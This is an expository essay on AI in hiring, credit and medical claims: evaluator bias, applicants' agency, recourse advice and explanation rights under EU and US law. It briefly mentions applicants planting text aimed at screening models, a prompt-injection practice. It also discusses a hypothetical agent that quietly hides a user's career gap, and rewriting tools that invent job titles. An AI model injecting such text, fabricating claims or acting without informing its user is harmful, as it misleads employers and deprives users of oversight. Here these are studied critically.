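Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of each letter to find out why some writers did better. When evaluators saw only the letter, they gave the most credit for similarity to the job description, nearly three times as much as for readability, the next feature. GPT-4o-mini stayed closer to the job description than any other writer, which helps explain its high rank. Once they had accounted for the measured features, knowing which model wrote a letter added almost nothing to the explanation.

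Similarity to the job description may deserve some credit, because a well-suited candidate's letter will tend to have more in common with it. But similarity also depends on which model writes the letter. GPT-4o-mini's letters were closer to the job description than other models' letters for the same candidates. Human employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored proposals after AI made them easy to produce. The AI evaluators still rewarded tailoring, even though AI had written every letter and tailoring was therefore no evidence of the applicant's effort. An employer that replaces human readers with a language model could start rewarding tailoring again after people had learned to discount it.

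The choice of evaluator matters too, but which one is fairest depends on the documents it sees. Pagan and colleagues measured how much the choice of writer affected each evaluator by adding up how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most affected evaluator when it saw only letters and the least affected when it also saw CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 was more affected when it also saw CVs, which made it the most affected of the nine. An employer therefore needs to test a model with the documents it will use in practice.

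### Why the two hiring audits differ so much

Xu and colleagues found a bias of up to 82%, while Pagan and colleagues used realistic materials and found average gaps of at most 0.12 points out of 10. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Xu and colleagues | Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | AI text against human text | One AI's text against another's |
| Models | GPT-4o and others of its generation | Mostly newer, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
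| What the evaluator saw | A summary of 30–80 words | A letter of about 350 words, a CV, or both |
| What the evaluator did | Picked one of two | Gave a score from 1 to 10 |

The choice of comparison probably accounts for most of the difference. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human text with another model's and changed nothing else, the largest bias fell from 82% to 15.5%. The materials evaluators see also matter, because a short summary alone gives them little to judge except the wording. Pagan and colleagues' largest gap fell by almost three quarters when evaluators saw the CV.

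The same preference can also look large or small depending on whether the evaluator picks between texts or scores them. Suppose an evaluator always rates its own text 0.1 points higher on a 10-point scale than an otherwise equal text. That difference looks trivial as a score, but if the evaluator has to pick one of the two, it will always pick its own, and its bias will be 100%. The 67–82% range is the gap between two probabilities, though Pagan and colleagues describe it as how often models favored their own résumés.

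Neither study isolates the effect of newer models. Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so their results do not show whether current models still favor AI text over human text as strongly as GPT-4o did.

### When wording decides between similar candidates

A preference for certain wording does little harm if real differences between candidates outweigh it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of artificial résumés for 186 real job postings. In some pairs, one résumé had all the relevant qualifications of the other and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the more qualified one 96% of the time, but many models didn't reach 95%, and they had more trouble when the two résumés were similar.

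In other pairs, the candidates had the same qualifications and the correct answer was to pick neither. The models often picked one anyway, so the choice must have depended on something irrelevant. An employer with hundreds of applications will have many near-equal candidates around the cutoff, so this could be common in practice. Self-preference could decide between those candidates even if the model nearly always recognizes an obviously better résumé.

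Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much presentation alone can change a decision. They created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways. Besides the original, these included a wordier version, an AI-polished one and one with the kind of errors software makes when extracting text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Language models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao then compared the candidates in pairs.

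Changing the presentation altered 29% to 46% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B identified the stronger candidate most often, 78% of the time, but 30% of its comparisons still changed. For the one model with results broken down by type of change, extraction errors had a larger effect than AI polish. An applicant could therefore lose a place because of the file format they chose, and would be very unlikely to suspect it.

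These numbers probably overstate how often a different person would get the job. Many pairs consisted of equally strong candidates, and a change from a tie to a narrow lead counts as an altered comparison. The models were also small and available for anyone to download, and larger commercial models may be more consistent.

### Human readers may react the opposite way

AI-written text can count against an applicant when people read it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025 in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). The program banned AI-written essays from 2023, but detection software flagged at least one essay in 56% of applications in 2025. The software flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise.

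Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. But Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for about 400 pieces of information about each applicant. Comparing essays of similar quality raises the estimate to 2.6 points. The typical AI user submitted more than two such essays, so the total reduction would be about 3.5 to 6 points. AI users may still have differed from other applicants in ways the data doesn't show.

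Without detection software, admissions staff given one AI-written and one human-written essay would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality and for whether AI had actually written them. The Dutch recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance with cover letters, so the ability to spot AI writing may depend on the reader and the type of text.

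An applicant who doesn't know who will read the text therefore can't tell whether polishing it with AI will help. It might raise their score with a screening model and then lower their standing with the recruiter who reads the shortlist. Because the program had banned AI, its staff may also have judged AI use more harshly than employers that allow it would.

### Applications that look alike

If many applicants use similar tools and evaluators reward similar features, applications may become harder to tell apart. Manning's *Is AI Taking the Personality Out of Recruitment* reports on a Resume Genius survey that recorded only the impressions of 1,000 US hiring managers. In it, 77% said that many résumés appear to be AI-generated, and about as many said that résumés had become better overall and better tailored to specific jobs.

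Pagan and colleagues measured how similar the letters were to each other, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Letters that one model wrote for different candidates for the same job scored 0.68 to 0.78, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for letters for different jobs. Much of a letter's content therefore comes from the job description, which every applicant has, rather than from the applicant. Human letters for the same job would also resemble each other, but the study had none to compare.

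Studies of essays do include that comparison. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. It also describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the chatbot suggested similar things to different people. Tailoring could likewise help each applicant but leave the employer with less variety to choose from. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review of such research, reports that admissions essays are converging on the kinds of stories institutions favor instead of revealing applicants' own backgrounds.

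Most of this work compares essays that people wrote alone with essays that AI wrote alone. Many applicants instead give an AI tool their own draft, and less is known about how similar the resulting essays are.

AI tools can also change the facts. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) examined automated rewrites of four résumés that each combined two careers. For a designer who also did front-end programming, the tool invented the job title "Design Engineer". For a German lawyer who also worked in localization, which adapts products for other countries, it described legal work as leading localization programs. The lawyer's rewrites averaged three such changes each, and the designer's averaged one. This pattern, from only four résumés, tentatively suggests that career changers are more at risk.

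An applicant who doesn't notice such a change unintentionally submits a false claim. The employer gets worse evidence, and the applicant may have to defend claims about work they never did. Some applicants try to mislead the software by adding text to their résumés meant for the screening model, not a human reader. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) investigates this practice.

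### Medical claims

In medical claims, a hospital can use AI to suggest billing codes, an insurer can use a decision model to approve or deny payment, and a patient can ask a chatbot to write an appeal. The insurer's decision should depend on whether the treatment was necessary and the policy covers it. None of the hiring studies tested such systems, so their numbers can't be used here. The discussion below applies the earlier reasoning to claims, using invented figures. It is not evidence of how any insurer or hospital behaves.

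Billing codes raise the same difficulty as the applicant who had forgotten a charity newsletter. Suppose software reads a doctor's notes and finds a condition that the doctor treated but didn't code. Adding that code makes the claim more accurate, while adding a code for a condition the patient never had is gaming. Both raise the payment, so if bills rise after a hospital adopts AI, someone would have to compare the codes with the patients' records to tell which had happened.

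The patient has less control than a job applicant. An applicant can at least read and correct a CV before sending it, whereas the hospital chooses the codes and the insurer chooses the model. If the insurer responds to inflated codes by denying more claims, a patient whose claim was accurate may have to pay the bill.

Reversal rates are easy to misread as a measure of how often an insurer's model is wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 10 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 8. The reversal rate is 80%, but that doesn't mean 80% of all the denials were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The same problem affects error rates that plaintiffs calculate from appeals and success rates from vendors that choose which appeals to send.

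Suppose chatbots make appeals so easy that patients appeal 400 of the 1,000 denials and win 160. The reversal rate has halved to 40%, although 20 times as many patients have had a denial overturned. To find out how often the model is wrong, independent doctors would need to review a random sample of all its denials, including those nobody appealed.

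## What it means to keep or lose agency

A patient whose chatbot writes a winning appeal gets the treatment paid for, but may never learn why the insurer refused or which argument changed the result. Whether the patient has kept their agency depends on which part of it matters most. A person has full agency over a decision if they:

- know what counts in it
- have a feasible act that would change the outcome
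- act for reasons they endorse
- can contest the result

People endorse their reasons if, after thinking it over, they would still stand by what they did and why they did it. They don't have to like the rule. Someone can find tailoring a CV tedious and still think the job is worth it.

### How the parts come apart

Suppose an AI agent finds a job, writes the application and gets its user hired, and the user never reads the application. The user acted effectively by switching the agent on, but doesn't know what the employer valued. They may stand by their choice to use an agent, but they can't endorse claims they have never seen, and will struggle to defend one if the employer later questions it.

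Other applicants know the rule exactly but can't meet it. Suppose an employer announces that its model rejects anyone with a career gap of more than a year, and an applicant spent two years caring for a parent. The applicant can't honestly edit the gap out of the CV, and can only look elsewhere or argue that the rule is unfair.

Someone who writes a letter in their own voice and loses to someone with an AI-polished letter has acted for reasons they endorse. They could have used a chatbot, but the result wouldn't have felt like theirs, and the rejection gave no indication that style had mattered. An offer to review the decision would help them little, because without a stated reason they have nothing specific to dispute.

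### The argument for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations in order to act and to contest. The argument treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and it has five premises:

1. People have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*.
2. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.
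3. Opaque decisions threaten it.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
5. The cost of giving explanations is tolerable for everyone affected.

Informed self-advocacy is people's ability to make their interests and values known to those who set the rules, to plan their behavior to meet those rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness.

The second premise covers some private organizations as well as governments. No one has to apply to a particular employer, but few people can do without a job. Vredenburgh adds that competition is fair only if people are about equally able to work out how to qualify.

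Vredenburgh illustrates the threat with teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a complex, proprietary model that rated their performance. They couldn't find anyone to explain why.

One objection to the fourth premise is that evidence of unfairness would be enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. They could learn their score without seeing why the test might be objectionable, so they also need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant.

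The premise about cost is the hardest to defend. A simple explanation may leave out what people need, a detailed one may be too complex for them to use, and giving everyone a personal one would be very expensive. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a general explanation of the rules, the reasons for them and what people can usually do to meet them, along with free help from experts and advocates. In Australia, an algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments treated annual income as if it were earned evenly through the year, so it sent false debt notices to seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

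Cordasco and Véliz dispute the fifth premise in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026). They argue that an explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and others can check it. Requiring both makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria instead of fixing them in advance. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, although explanations may still be needed for legality, fairness or trust in particular cases. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg also object that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to the summary in MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025).

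Explaining a model that finds subtle patterns in thousands of careers could make it less accurate. But SHRM found that many employers have no formal way of checking whether their AI works, so those employers have no basis for claiming that explaining a model would reduce its accuracy.

Vredenburgh takes no position on exactly which employment decisions require explanations, and treats a single job application as lower-stakes than a single credit decision.

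### An agent that doesn't inform its user

When a decision distributes benefits, Vredenburgh allows that the free experts could be AI systems that answer people's questions. An agent that advocates well for its user but tells them nothing is less satisfactory.

Suppose an agent learns from thousands of applications that a popular screening model gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps. It lists a user's jobs by year instead of by month, which hides a nine-month gap, and the user gets an interview. Two years later the user takes another long break, still unaware that gaps matter. The agent got a good result but left the user unable to consider the effect of gaps when planning their career. It also can't represent the user's interests and values accurately if it never asks about them.

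The agent could do better at holding employers to account. It could notice that an employer had recorded a wrong date and ask for a correction. If it had many users, it could also find patterns that no single applicant would see. Vredenburgh wants experts who hear from many people partly for this reason.

A silent agent therefore gives its user at most one of the three abilities. But the user doesn't need to follow every step, and Vredenburgh accepts that people have better things to do than study every institution that affects them. It would probably be enough for the agent to ask about the user's aims, pass on what it learns about the rules, and check before doing anything the user might object to.

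### When every employer uses the same model

A rejected applicant can usually try another employer. Some philosophers argue that a single arbitrary rejection therefore wrongs nobody, unless it is discriminatory or the employer has promised to use other criteria. An employer that rejects good people over their choice of font mostly harms itself. On this view, the moral problem arises when many decision-makers share a model, because the same people can then lose nearly all their opportunities.

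Suppose 100 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 20 of them. If the models make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, so everyone probably passes at least one. If all five employers use the same model, it rejects the same 20 people every time. Both cases produce 100 wrongful rejections, but in the second, those 20 people gain nothing by applying to the other employers.

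An audit that compares protected groups could miss the problem, because the 20 people may not share a race, sex or age. Using different vendors may not solve it either if they trained their models on similar data. Even an accurate model may not justify such wide exclusion, since serving employers' interests is a weak reason to close a whole occupation to someone.

Employers could instead keep several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and pick one at random for each application. That would make it worthwhile to apply again, although it wouldn't help anyone whom all the models misjudge.

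### How people present themselves to an AI

Applicants who learn that an AI will assess them often don't learn what it rewards. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people tended to describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI assessor rather than a human one. The table shows average self-ratings from 1 to 7, scored so that higher means more analytical. The effect size is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations.

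| Setting | Participants | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for an event-planning job | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |

These effects are small to moderate. An effect of 0.25 puts the average person in the AI group at about the 60th percentile of the human group. The freelancers were real applicants on Upwork, but Goergen and colleagues couldn't guarantee random assignment there.

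The effect also appeared when something was at stake. In one experiment, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four of them analytical, to qualify for a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes sum to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median sum was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person.

In another experiment, people who described themselves without any assessment rated their analytical thinking at 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting an AI therefore shifted people's ratings more than twice as far from their ordinary self-description as expecting a human did.

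People seem to have presented themselves differently to AI because they believed it values analysis over intuition. When participants were asked to consider why their expectations might be wrong, they presented themselves much as they would to a human. When others had to think of why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions, the difference slightly reversed. Having an AI assess people first and a human make the final decision reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

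Such shifts could change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer required a rating above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. They chose that cutoff as an illustration, and some people would cross it just because their answers vary a little from day to day.

These results complicate the case for disclosure. Telling people only that an AI will assess them encourages them to change how they present themselves without helping them do it well. They may also guess wrong about what the AI rewards. The AI evaluators that Pagan and colleagues tested on cover letters gave the most credit for similarity to the job description.

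Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, "We become what we believe AI wants to see." The experiments show that people describe themselves differently for an AI, but they don't show that people become different.

### When a score replaces a person's own aims

People can adopt a metric as their goal instead of only performing for it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) defines the title term as what happens when a person has rich or still-developing values, their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning unchanged.

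Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied US law school rankings. Before the rankings, students often chose a school by comparing schools' missions, which pushed them to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterward, most prospective students seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school they could.

People can respond to a metric without undergoing value capture. A student who plans to practice immigration law might want a well-ranked school for the influence it brings, but turn down the highest-ranked one because another teaches the subject better. The student is using the ranking only as a tool and can ignore it when it doesn't serve their aims.

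Suppose a nurse who wants to work with children uses a résumé checker that gives each application a match score. In ordinary use, the score helps the nurse improve a CV for a children's hospital. But if the nurse starts applying wherever the score is highest, and ends up pursuing administrative jobs, the score now determines the direction of the search. The nurse might still sincerely say that working with children matters most. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because people's stated values stay the same while the metric determines how they apply them from day to day.

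Nguyen argues that people are harmed when they stop adjusting their values to their own experience, and compares this to buying values off the rack. It can happen even when someone willingly adopts a metric. Nguyen doesn't object to getting values from other people, which everyone does.

An AI agent could have a similar effect without changing its user's values. If the nurse tells an agent to get as many interviews as possible, it may get many, but few in children's wards. The nurse would have to review the results now and then to notice this.

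The experiments on AI assessment don't demonstrate value capture, because people can play up their analytical side to get a job without coming to value it more.

### What job seekers do about AI screening

For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people between June and September 2024. Several used software to work out what employers' systems might look for. One pasted job descriptions into a word cloud generator to find the most frequent words, because reading a whole description and remembering which words recurred was tiring. Another asked ChatGPT what keywords it would look for.

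AI tools also misrepresented participants. LinkedIn's AI writing feature repeatedly wrote that one participant could program in languages they didn't know, such as Java. It also presented them as good at psychology when they wanted to emphasize their work with data. Participants believed that screening software also judged layout and other visual features, which some of them couldn't see and so couldn't correct. The interviews show what participants experienced and believed, but not how employers' software scored them.

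One participant refused to use AI because they didn't want employers to use it on them. They worried that an automated check would reject everyone who doesn't drive, whereas a person might still call them for an interview. Refusing let them act on their principles, but it couldn't stop an employer from screening them with AI.

Many sighted applicants refuse AI as well. Walker reports that 38% of US applicants say they have walked away from a job because it included an AI interview. *Better Together* (2025) describes a study of applicants for tech roles in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview reduced the share who continued by about 53%. The effect was concentrated among women and the most qualified applicants. Refusal best protects the agency of people who need the job least, because they have other offers to turn to.

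Applicants who stay face conflicting pressures. *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests* (Jones, 2026) reports research by the jobs site CV-Library in which people changed their CVs because they expected an AI to read them. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young job seekers are also rewriting CVs for fear of sounding like AI. They have some reason to worry, since 90% of recruiters in a survey covered by *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI.

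Some people use AI to hide true information. *Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters* (Sandle, 2026) describes candidates who remove signs of age and seniority because they fear human judgment as much as automated screening. If age would have misled the reader, hiding it may make the decision more valid. It also gives candidates some influence over the outcome, though they may resent having to hide their experience.

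### The case for an AI advocate

Concern about AI-written applications can make applications before AI seem fairer than they were. Some applicants have always had a relative who could edit a cover letter or the money to pay a coach, while others had neither or were applying in their second or third language. Elegant prose is a poor sign of who would do a warehouse job well, yet it could still affect who got an interview. A chatbot that turns a plain account of someone's experience into a clear letter can help the employer see the applicant's merit.

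Some evidence supports this. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, evaluators also judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers had used ChatGPT.

Delegation doesn't necessarily reduce agency. Few clients could write their lawyer's legal arguments, and many don't read them. But a tenant whose lawyer knows the procedure usually has more control over the outcome of an eviction case than one who has to fight it alone. If agency required people to understand every word written for them, mostly well-educated people would have it.

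Behm's complaint depended on his father's legal knowledge, and a good AI agent might have helped another applicant with the same test result file a similar one. For people who can't afford a lawyer, an agent could explain a rejection letter in their own language, find the appeal deadline and draft the appeal the same evening. When someone can't complete an online form because it is inaccessible, delegating the task may be their only way to apply.

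### What the comparison with a lawyer requires

Clients can trust lawyers partly because lawyers owe them loyalty and can lose their license for betraying them. No comparable profession governs AI agents. For instance, a job platform that earns its money from employers might offer applicants a free agent that steers them toward the employers that pay the platform most.

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) proposes that people own and control their agents, which could act as fiduciaries, bound to serve their users' interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) also favors agents that work for users, but concedes that ensuring their loyalty is far from solved. Agents may fail to follow instructions, and companies that start out serving users may later find it more profitable to stop.

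Competition for jobs creates a further conflict of interest. A lawyer generally can't represent both sides in a lawsuit, but one AI company may write cover letters for 200 people who want the same job. It can help all of them describe their experience clearly, but it can't give each of them an advantage over the other 199.

Users need to understand what an agent does for them, but not every detail. A client should know what their lawyer claims on their behalf and make the big decisions, such as whether to settle. Similarly, a job applicant should approve the facts their agent puts in an application and choose which jobs to pursue.

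People may approve drafts without checking them closely. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes University of Pennsylvania research on people who accept AI's seemingly authoritative answers instead of thinking critically. On Freelancer.com, workers submitted most of the AI tool's drafts within a minute. An agent that asks "Did you lead this project or just work on it?" would probably get more meaningful approval than one that shows a finished page and a Send button.

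Unequal access to agents could undo much of their benefit. If only some people have a good agent, it becomes one more advantage that others lack, as Behm's father was. The choice of AI tool already affects how screening models score applicants. Vredenburgh's free experts and advocates would help if people can use them. A free agent that doesn't work with a screen reader would exclude some of the people who need it most.

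Even a loyal, free and easily understood agent would lack the procedures that lawyers rely on in court. A court has to hear both sides and usually gives reasons, and the losing side can often appeal. A screening model takes in an application and returns a score, so the agent can't ask why the application scored badly or answer doubts about it. The agent can do little more than apply for the next job unless the employer or the law provides a way to challenge the result.

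## Explanations, legal challenges and collective action

A rejected applicant can ask what to change, challenge the decision legally, or join with others to try to change the model. Asking for advice on what to change, called recourse, seems simplest because software can generate the advice for everyone the model rejects, and nobody needs a lawyer. But the advice can stop working once many people follow it.

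### Three kinds of advice for a rejected borrower

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each $100 they have left over each month and one point for each $1,000 in their bank account, and approves anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant with $400 left over and $2,000 in the bank has 6 points. Spare income helps people repay. Their bank balance on the day they apply is mostly a sign of the state of their finances, and they can raise it for a day with a relative's money.

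König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three methods of choosing advice. The table applies them to this applicant.

| Method | What it looks for | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The easiest change in features that turns a no into a yes | Have $6,000 in the account |
| Causal recourse | The easiest action that will probably lead to a yes | Borrow $4,000 from a relative for the day |
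| Improvement-focused recourse | The easiest action that will probably make the person able to repay | End a $200-a-month car lease |

A counterfactual explanation only compares sets of features, whereas causal recourse accounts for how an action changes every feature. Ending the lease adds 2 points at once, and the money saved adds $2,000 to the account over ten months, for another 2 points. Causal recourse counts both effects. But its goal is still approval, so it recommends borrowing $4,000 from a relative for a day if that is easier. Improvement-focused recourse rules this out, because the borrowed money doesn't make the applicant better able to repay a loan. If the lender's model is accurate, an applicant who becomes able to repay will probably be approved too.

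### When many people follow the same advice

Suppose the lender approves people if at least 70% of past borrowers with the same features repaid. So far, 100 borrowers have had $400 left over each month and $6,000 in the bank, and 80 of them repaid. Then 300 rejected applicants follow the counterfactual advice and borrow money to reach the same balance. The lender approves them, and only 120 repay. The repayment rate for all 400 borrowers is now 50%, so the retrained model rejects anyone with these features, including later applicants who follow the advice and people whose savings are real. At the new borrowers' 40% repayment rate, 34 borrowed balances would have been enough to bring the overall rate below 70%.

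Recourse has *performative validity* if the retrained model still accepts everyone who followed the advice and would have been accepted by the old model, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. König and colleagues give the example of an employer whose model rewards activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Tools already exist that automatically add activity to a person's GitHub record every day. If enough applicants use them, the retrained model will stop rewarding GitHub activity, and the people who took the advice will have wasted their time.

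AI agents could speed this up, because a shared tool can change thousands of applications before the lender next retrains.

### When improvement-focused advice survives retraining

König and colleagues prove that advice can lose its validity in only two ways, provided that no unobserved factor influences several of the variables at once. The first is that the advice tells people to change a symptom of the target, as with the bank balance. The second is that the model or the advice uses symptoms to decide who should do what. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse can fail in both ways. Improvement-focused recourse can fail only in the second way, because it never recommends changing a symptom.

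In one of their examples, whether a programmer is qualified depends on having a degree and on working well independently, which the employer can't see. Half of applicants have degrees, and 55% of those are qualified. All applicants with degrees have GitHub activity, so the employer can't use it to tell which of them are qualified. Applicants without a degree have GitHub activity only if they are qualified, and the employer rejects those who have none.

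Suppose everyone it rejects then gets a degree. Only about 18% of them become qualified, because most don't work well independently. Once they have degrees, they look like all the other graduates. When they make up a fifth of the data, the share of graduates who are qualified drops to about 43%. The employer requires at least 50%, so its updated model rejects every graduate.

A method that estimated each person's own chance of becoming qualified would arrive at the 18% figure and could search for better advice, while one that relied on the average effect of a degree might still recommend getting one.

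Advice to change only causes is safe if neither the model nor the method that chooses the advice uses symptoms, though dropping them may make the model less accurate. It is also safe if the hidden influences change between applications, as a person's mood might, or if people's features reveal the same amount about those influences before and after they act, as in many simple relationships where effects add up.

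König and colleagues tested the methods by simulating how people would respond to their advice, using five kinds of artificial data and a model of college admissions fitted to real grades. They made the symptom easier to change than the cause, which made this a hard test for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, and both recommended changing the symptom. When a third of the training data came from people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate in the college example dropped by nearly 80% after retraining. Improvement-focused recourse kept its acceptance rate in every setting, including some that the theorems don't cover.

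König and colleagues acknowledge that lenders and employers seldom have the causal knowledge that improvement-focused recourse requires. Following the advice can also take far more effort. Earning a master's degree takes years, and the employer may have changed its model several times by then. Even retraining a model on the same data can invalidate advice, according to earlier studies that König and colleagues cite.

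### What EU data protection law gives a rejected person

Companies rarely volunteer advice, so people often have none to follow or dispute. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can demand human review, give their side and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, and the company normally has a month to answer.

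An employer might reply that software only ranked the applicants and a recruiter made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this defense in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit score that volunteers tried to reverse-engineer. The court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The case was about credit, but the same reasoning might cover a hiring model if recruiters never look below the top of its list.

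In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. It might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because the person couldn't understand it.

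This gives people something they can act on, but it closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. From a true counterfactual explanation, the borrower could learn that a balance of $6,000 would have led to approval. That helps them check for a mistake in their data or argue that the rule is unreasonable, but it doesn't mean that the same change will work next year or make them better able to repay.

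Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case. A country can't pass a law that always gives trade secrets priority. The person may still never see the information, and such a challenge takes far longer than most job searches.

### The EU AI Act's right to an explanation

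The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out many cases in which software advises a person who then decides. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

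The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't expressly include a private insurer's decision to deny a medical claim.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 today. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change that date, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists no later date for that chapter. But the amendment postponed the rules that define and regulate these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. An employer could argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody yet has a right to an explanation. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article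 86 too if they had wanted to delay that right.

Even if the right already applies, people will find it harder to use until organizations have to tell them that a high-risk system helped decide about them. That duty has also been postponed, and applicants who don't know that an employer used AI are unlikely to ask what it did.

Some systems may stay outside the new rules for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a grace period for systems lawfully on the market before the deadline. It lasts until a system's design changes significantly. Hiring models change often, so it will matter whether retraining one on new applications counts as a significant change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the amendment, attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

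An explanation under Article 86 may also be too general to act on. An employer could perhaps satisfy it by saying that its model ranked 300 people by skills and experience and that a recruiter read the top 30. The applicant would learn that they ranked too low, but not whether the reason was a missing qualification or a clumsy sentence. That answer would contain too little detail to reveal any trade secrets.

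### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American borrowers have had more specific rights for decades, under what are called adverse-action rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for those reasons. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied it, get a free copy and dispute any errors.

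The reasons are more useful when they refer to something the borrower can change. Someone told "balances too high compared with credit limits" can lower their balances, although they still won't know by how much, while "credit history too short" means they can only wait. Lenders don't have to publish their formulas, which largely protects their trade secrets, but they must give reasons even if the formula is secret or complicated. They have to explain what counted against the applicant, not what would help the applicant repay, so the reasons can lead to the same short-lived fixes as a counterfactual explanation.

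Job applicants have less right to an explanation. Before rejecting someone because of an outside agency's background check, an employer must give them a copy so they have a chance to correct it. No general federal law requires an employer to explain why its own model gave an application a low score, and lawyers disagree about whether the background-check rule covers scores from a hiring vendor.

Patients are often better placed. A health plan from a private employer must give specific reasons when it denies a claim and, on request, provide any internal guideline it relied on. Patients can appeal to the plan and, on questions of medical judgment, usually take the dispute to an independent reviewer. A doctor can read and respond to a guideline, but it is less clear what a plan would have to hand over if it relied on a trained model instead.

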